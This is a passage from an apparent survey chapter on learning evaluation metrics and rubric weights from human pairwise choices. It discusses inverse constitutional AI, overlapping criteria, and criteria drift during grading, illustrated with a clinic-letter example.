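For product descriptions, the improvement means that the method ordered about 69% of pairs, excluding ties, as people did, instead of 64%. The gains on simplification and helpfulness were small. For travel plans, the method had only 37 training examples, and its results varied widely between runs. Its correlation on this task fell to about zero with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model.

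### Compressing choices into principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) start from a set of choices and look for a "constitution", a list of at most n written principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. Their algorithm prompts a model to propose principles that explain sampled choices, groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the data and discards the ones that do badly.

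The resulting list is easy to read but incomplete as a decision rule. In the annotator's first choice, "prefer the more accurate letter" and "prefer the plainer letter" favor different letters, and the list doesn't specify which principle takes priority. A linear metric resolves such conflicts through its weights, but a constitution leaves them to whoever applies the principles.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They used six language models to extract principles from three sets of choices between chatbot answers, then applied the same principles in several ways. They also tried a refined procedure that drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples of their successes and failures. The table gives average agreement with held-out choices, where guessing would score 50%.

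| How the principles decide | Original | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and chooses | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each applicable principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |

The first two rules chose the same answer only 73% of the time with the original principles and 78% with the refined ones. The language model's advantage on the original list probably came from its own preferences among answers, which it could apply wherever the principles were vague. If so, part of the 64.5% is weak evidence about the constitution. Voting on the original principles also agreed with 69.5% of the training choices but only 60.7% of new ones, which suggests that some principles fit chance patterns in the training data.

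The wording of a principle does not determine how models apply it either. When two different models both classified an original principle as applicable, their judgments of which answer it favoured matched 72% of the time. Repeated judgments by the same model matched about 80% of the time. A clinic that switches to a different judge model may therefore change its metric even if the wording of its principles stays the same.

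### Criteria that overlap

Suppose the clinic replaces plain language with two criteria, everyday words and short sentences, and leaves out kindness. If each letter so far has received the same mark on both criteria, and we call that letter's mark m, the two criteria add (w₂ + w₃)m to its score. The choices can then reveal the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately. Weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) on accuracy, words and sentences all rank these letters in the same order, so they can't be distinguished by testing on held-out letters from the same source either.

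The division matters once the clinic adopts a model that writes short sentences full of medical terms. Suppose a new letter has marks (4, 2, 5) and an old one has marks (4, 4, 4). The old letter scores higher under the first set of weights, by 4.0 to 3.2, but the new one scores higher under the last, by 4.4 to 4.0.

Criteria that partly overlap cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose two criteria's mark differences have equal spread and correlation ρ, and that preferences are weak. Each choice then adds information about the sum of the two weights in proportion to 1 + ρ, and about the difference between them in proportion to 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9 the ratio is 19 to 1, so learning how the weight is divided between the criteria takes about 19 times as many choices as learning the total to the same accuracy.

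Criteria for judging text often seem to overlap. Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted 15 dimensions from language-model answers, including conciseness, structure and clarity. By their measure, the other 14 dimensions predicted an average of 46% of the variation in each one, compared with 10 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. A judge that marks by general impression would add to the overlap, because that impression would raise or lower all its marks together.

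The comparison of nine weightings shows that predictive accuracy can constrain the weights very little. On the six benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, the best and worst weightings differed by only 1.6 to 4.2 points. Their own method came first on all six. It asks a language model, rather than people, which of two criteria is more important, gives the winner a fixed multiple of the loser's weight, and finds the weights that best fit these ratios. Once the multiple reached 2, raising it further barely changed accuracy. The comparisons therefore determine only the order of importance, and the researchers choose how much the weights differ.

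Small differences in prediction can still lead to large differences after training. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, using the rubric scores as its reward. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with their own weights. Training moves a model towards answers that score highly, which may include combinations of rubric scores that were rare in the original pairs.

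Several methods reduce the damage from overlapping criteria without finding the true weights. Shen and colleagues estimate the correlations between criteria from unlabelled answers and lower the weights of those that move together. With GPT-4o as judge and their improved criteria, these weights agreed with 73.7% of the Chatbot Arena choices, against 71.2% for equal weights. The method only partly corrects for overlap. If three criteria have equal variance and two of them are nearly identical, the pair gets a combined weight about 1.4 times that of the third, although a single criterion in the pair's place would get the same weight as the third. Because the weights are estimated from unlabelled answers, they also don't reflect which criteria people care about.

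The regression in *AutoMetrics* handles overlapping criteria differently, making each criterion's weight proportional to its own covariance with the human ratings. Two near-duplicates therefore get nearly equal weights, even if raters care about only one of them. This weighting keeps the predictions stable, but the percentages of "importance" in the reports don't reliably show how anyone trades off the criteria.

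Better questions would help more. The learner can look for a letter with everyday words and long sentences, pair it with one that has uncommon words and short sentences, and ask the annotator to choose. If no such letters exist, a language model can write them.

Researchers can also ask people directly about the inferred criteria. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed some groups of participants the preferences that the model had inferred from each choice and let them make corrections. Confirming or deleting the inferences raised held-out accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films (−0.7, within chance). Choosing a strength for each preference added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, even for films in the confirm-or-delete group, where the corrections didn't improve accuracy. A person's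 approval of her inferred weights is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### Criteria that change during grading

People often discover what they want from a text by reading examples. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs and build automatic checks that matched their grades. The model's task was to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets.

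Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of them were. Another was unsure whether a hashtag could count as an entity and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study was small and its sessions were short, so it shows that drift happens but not how common or lasting it is.

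Metric elicitation assumes that the oracle applies the same function to the same list of statistics for every question. Adding a criterion breaks this assumption by lengthening the list, and reinterpreting a criterion breaks it by changing what an entry measures. A change in weights, by contrast, leaves the list the same.

Suppose the annotator reads a letter that never mentions the next appointment and realises that this matters to her. She looks back at her first choice and finds that the letter she picked gave the appointment date and the other did not. If the judge gives them 5 marks and 1 mark on this new criterion, whose weight is n, her choice shows only that

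a < 2p + 4n.

It no longer limits accuracy to twice the weight of plain language.

Her choice is still useful because she made it between whole letters. If the clinic kept the old letters and not just their marks, it can mark them on the new criterion and fit the weights again. This is the best response to the first kind of drift. It assumes the new criterion already influenced her choices before she could name it. If she has changed her mind instead, the old choices are misleading, and the clinic can find this out only by asking her to repeat some of the comparisons.

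Some of the drift may be a reaction to the sample. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that people expanded their criteria after reading outputs, and raises the question of whether this was genuine drift or a response to the peculiarities of those outputs. A criterion that only reflects such peculiarities would be of little use on other letters. Testing the revised rubric on choices between new letters would help to distinguish such criteria from genuine drift.

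Later tools make revising the criteria part of the method. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which builds scoring rules by comparing outputs that a user has scored alike with those she has scored differently. *RubricCraft* (2026) tests a rubric against real attempts at the task and repairs it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) revises criteria during training, when a model's answers keep changing and new faults appear. Another language model compares pairs of answers and adds criteria. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this worked better than a fixed rubric written by people. Because a model proposes the new criteria, a person would still have to check that she wants them.

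Some evidence also suggests that the weights people give to criteria can stay stable while their ratings change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea repeated. Their two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect), but the relative importance of the criteria in their overall ratings remained stable. The team had also tuned a system to the first round's ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once the team adjusted for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

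Comparisons would avoid part of this problem, because a rater who becomes more generous to every idea raises both options' scores by the same amount. But the researchers received a list of eight criteria before they began, so the study could not detect drift caused by people discovering new criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle permanently with more time, since each change to the model can produce kinds of output that nobody has judged before.
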